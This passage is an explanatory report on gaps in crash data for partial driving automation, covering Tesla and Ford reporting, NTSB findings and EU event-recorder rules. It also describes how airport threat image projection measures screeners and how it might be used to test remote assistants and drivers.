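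Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 crash reports, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers filed fewer than ten each. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of such crashes. Telemetry alerted Tesla to 83% of the crashes it reported. Ford's telemetry does not transmit airbag deployment, and it was the source for at most two of the company's 35 reports. More than half of new cars from nine other large manufacturers had lane centring in the 2023 model year, so the number of cars on the road is unlikely to explain the whole gap in reports. Differences in telemetry would therefore partly affect any comparison of drivers of different makes based on these reports.

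Even when a crash is reported, the data needed to explain it may be missing. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not record the crash, and one telemetry programme missed the last five and a half minutes. In Philadelphia, the module saved only the two seconds before impact, and its images of the road were very blurred. The NTSB needed Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier to read the data. Without that help, investigators could not have established that the automation was on.

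The European Union has required event recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, the recorders store the state of safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The United States has no such requirement for partial automation, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a planned proposal for one. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require better recordings and automatic notification of carmakers. Those changes would make it clearer what went wrong in each crash, but they would not provide a count of the errors that drivers caught.

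### Fictional threats in airport screening

Airport security has a method that counts caught errors. Screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of baggage, but real bombs are so rare that most screeners never see one. In threat image projection, software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these inserted threats. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum rate and let them return only after they pass a test.

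The method also changes the performance it measures, because screeners see far more threats than they otherwise would and get regular feedback. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* describes keeping officers attentive as one of the method's purposes. If an airport switched the software off, its screeners might therefore do worse than their scores suggested.

Fictional threats also have to look real. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that about a third had visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

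Scoring individuals reliably takes many trials. At a European airport where 728 screeners were shown about 1.2 million fictional threats over four years, around 100 per screener gave a reasonably reliable score, as long as the threats were hard enough. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends a large library of representative threats. Airports also have to count false alarms, as in a hospital test.

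The closest match in transport is the remote assistant who handles requests from driverless cars. A company could insert recorded scenes in which the car proposes either a safe move or a dangerous one, such as passing a parked lorry as a cyclist approaches. An assistant who handles 100 requests a shift, 200 shifts a year, answers 20,000 requests, so 100 dangerous recorded scenes would make up only 0.5% of the year's work. The software must never send answers to recorded scenes to a real car, and should insert the scenes only when no real car is waiting.

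Testing drivers and pilots with false hazards could be dangerous. A driver who swerved to avoid a fictional pedestrian could cause a real crash, and a pilot might act on a false instrument reading. A car could instead show a harmless symbol near the driver's view of the road and time how long the driver takes to acknowledge it. This would measure attention to the symbol but not whether the driver could steer around a stationary car, and the symbol might itself distract the driver.
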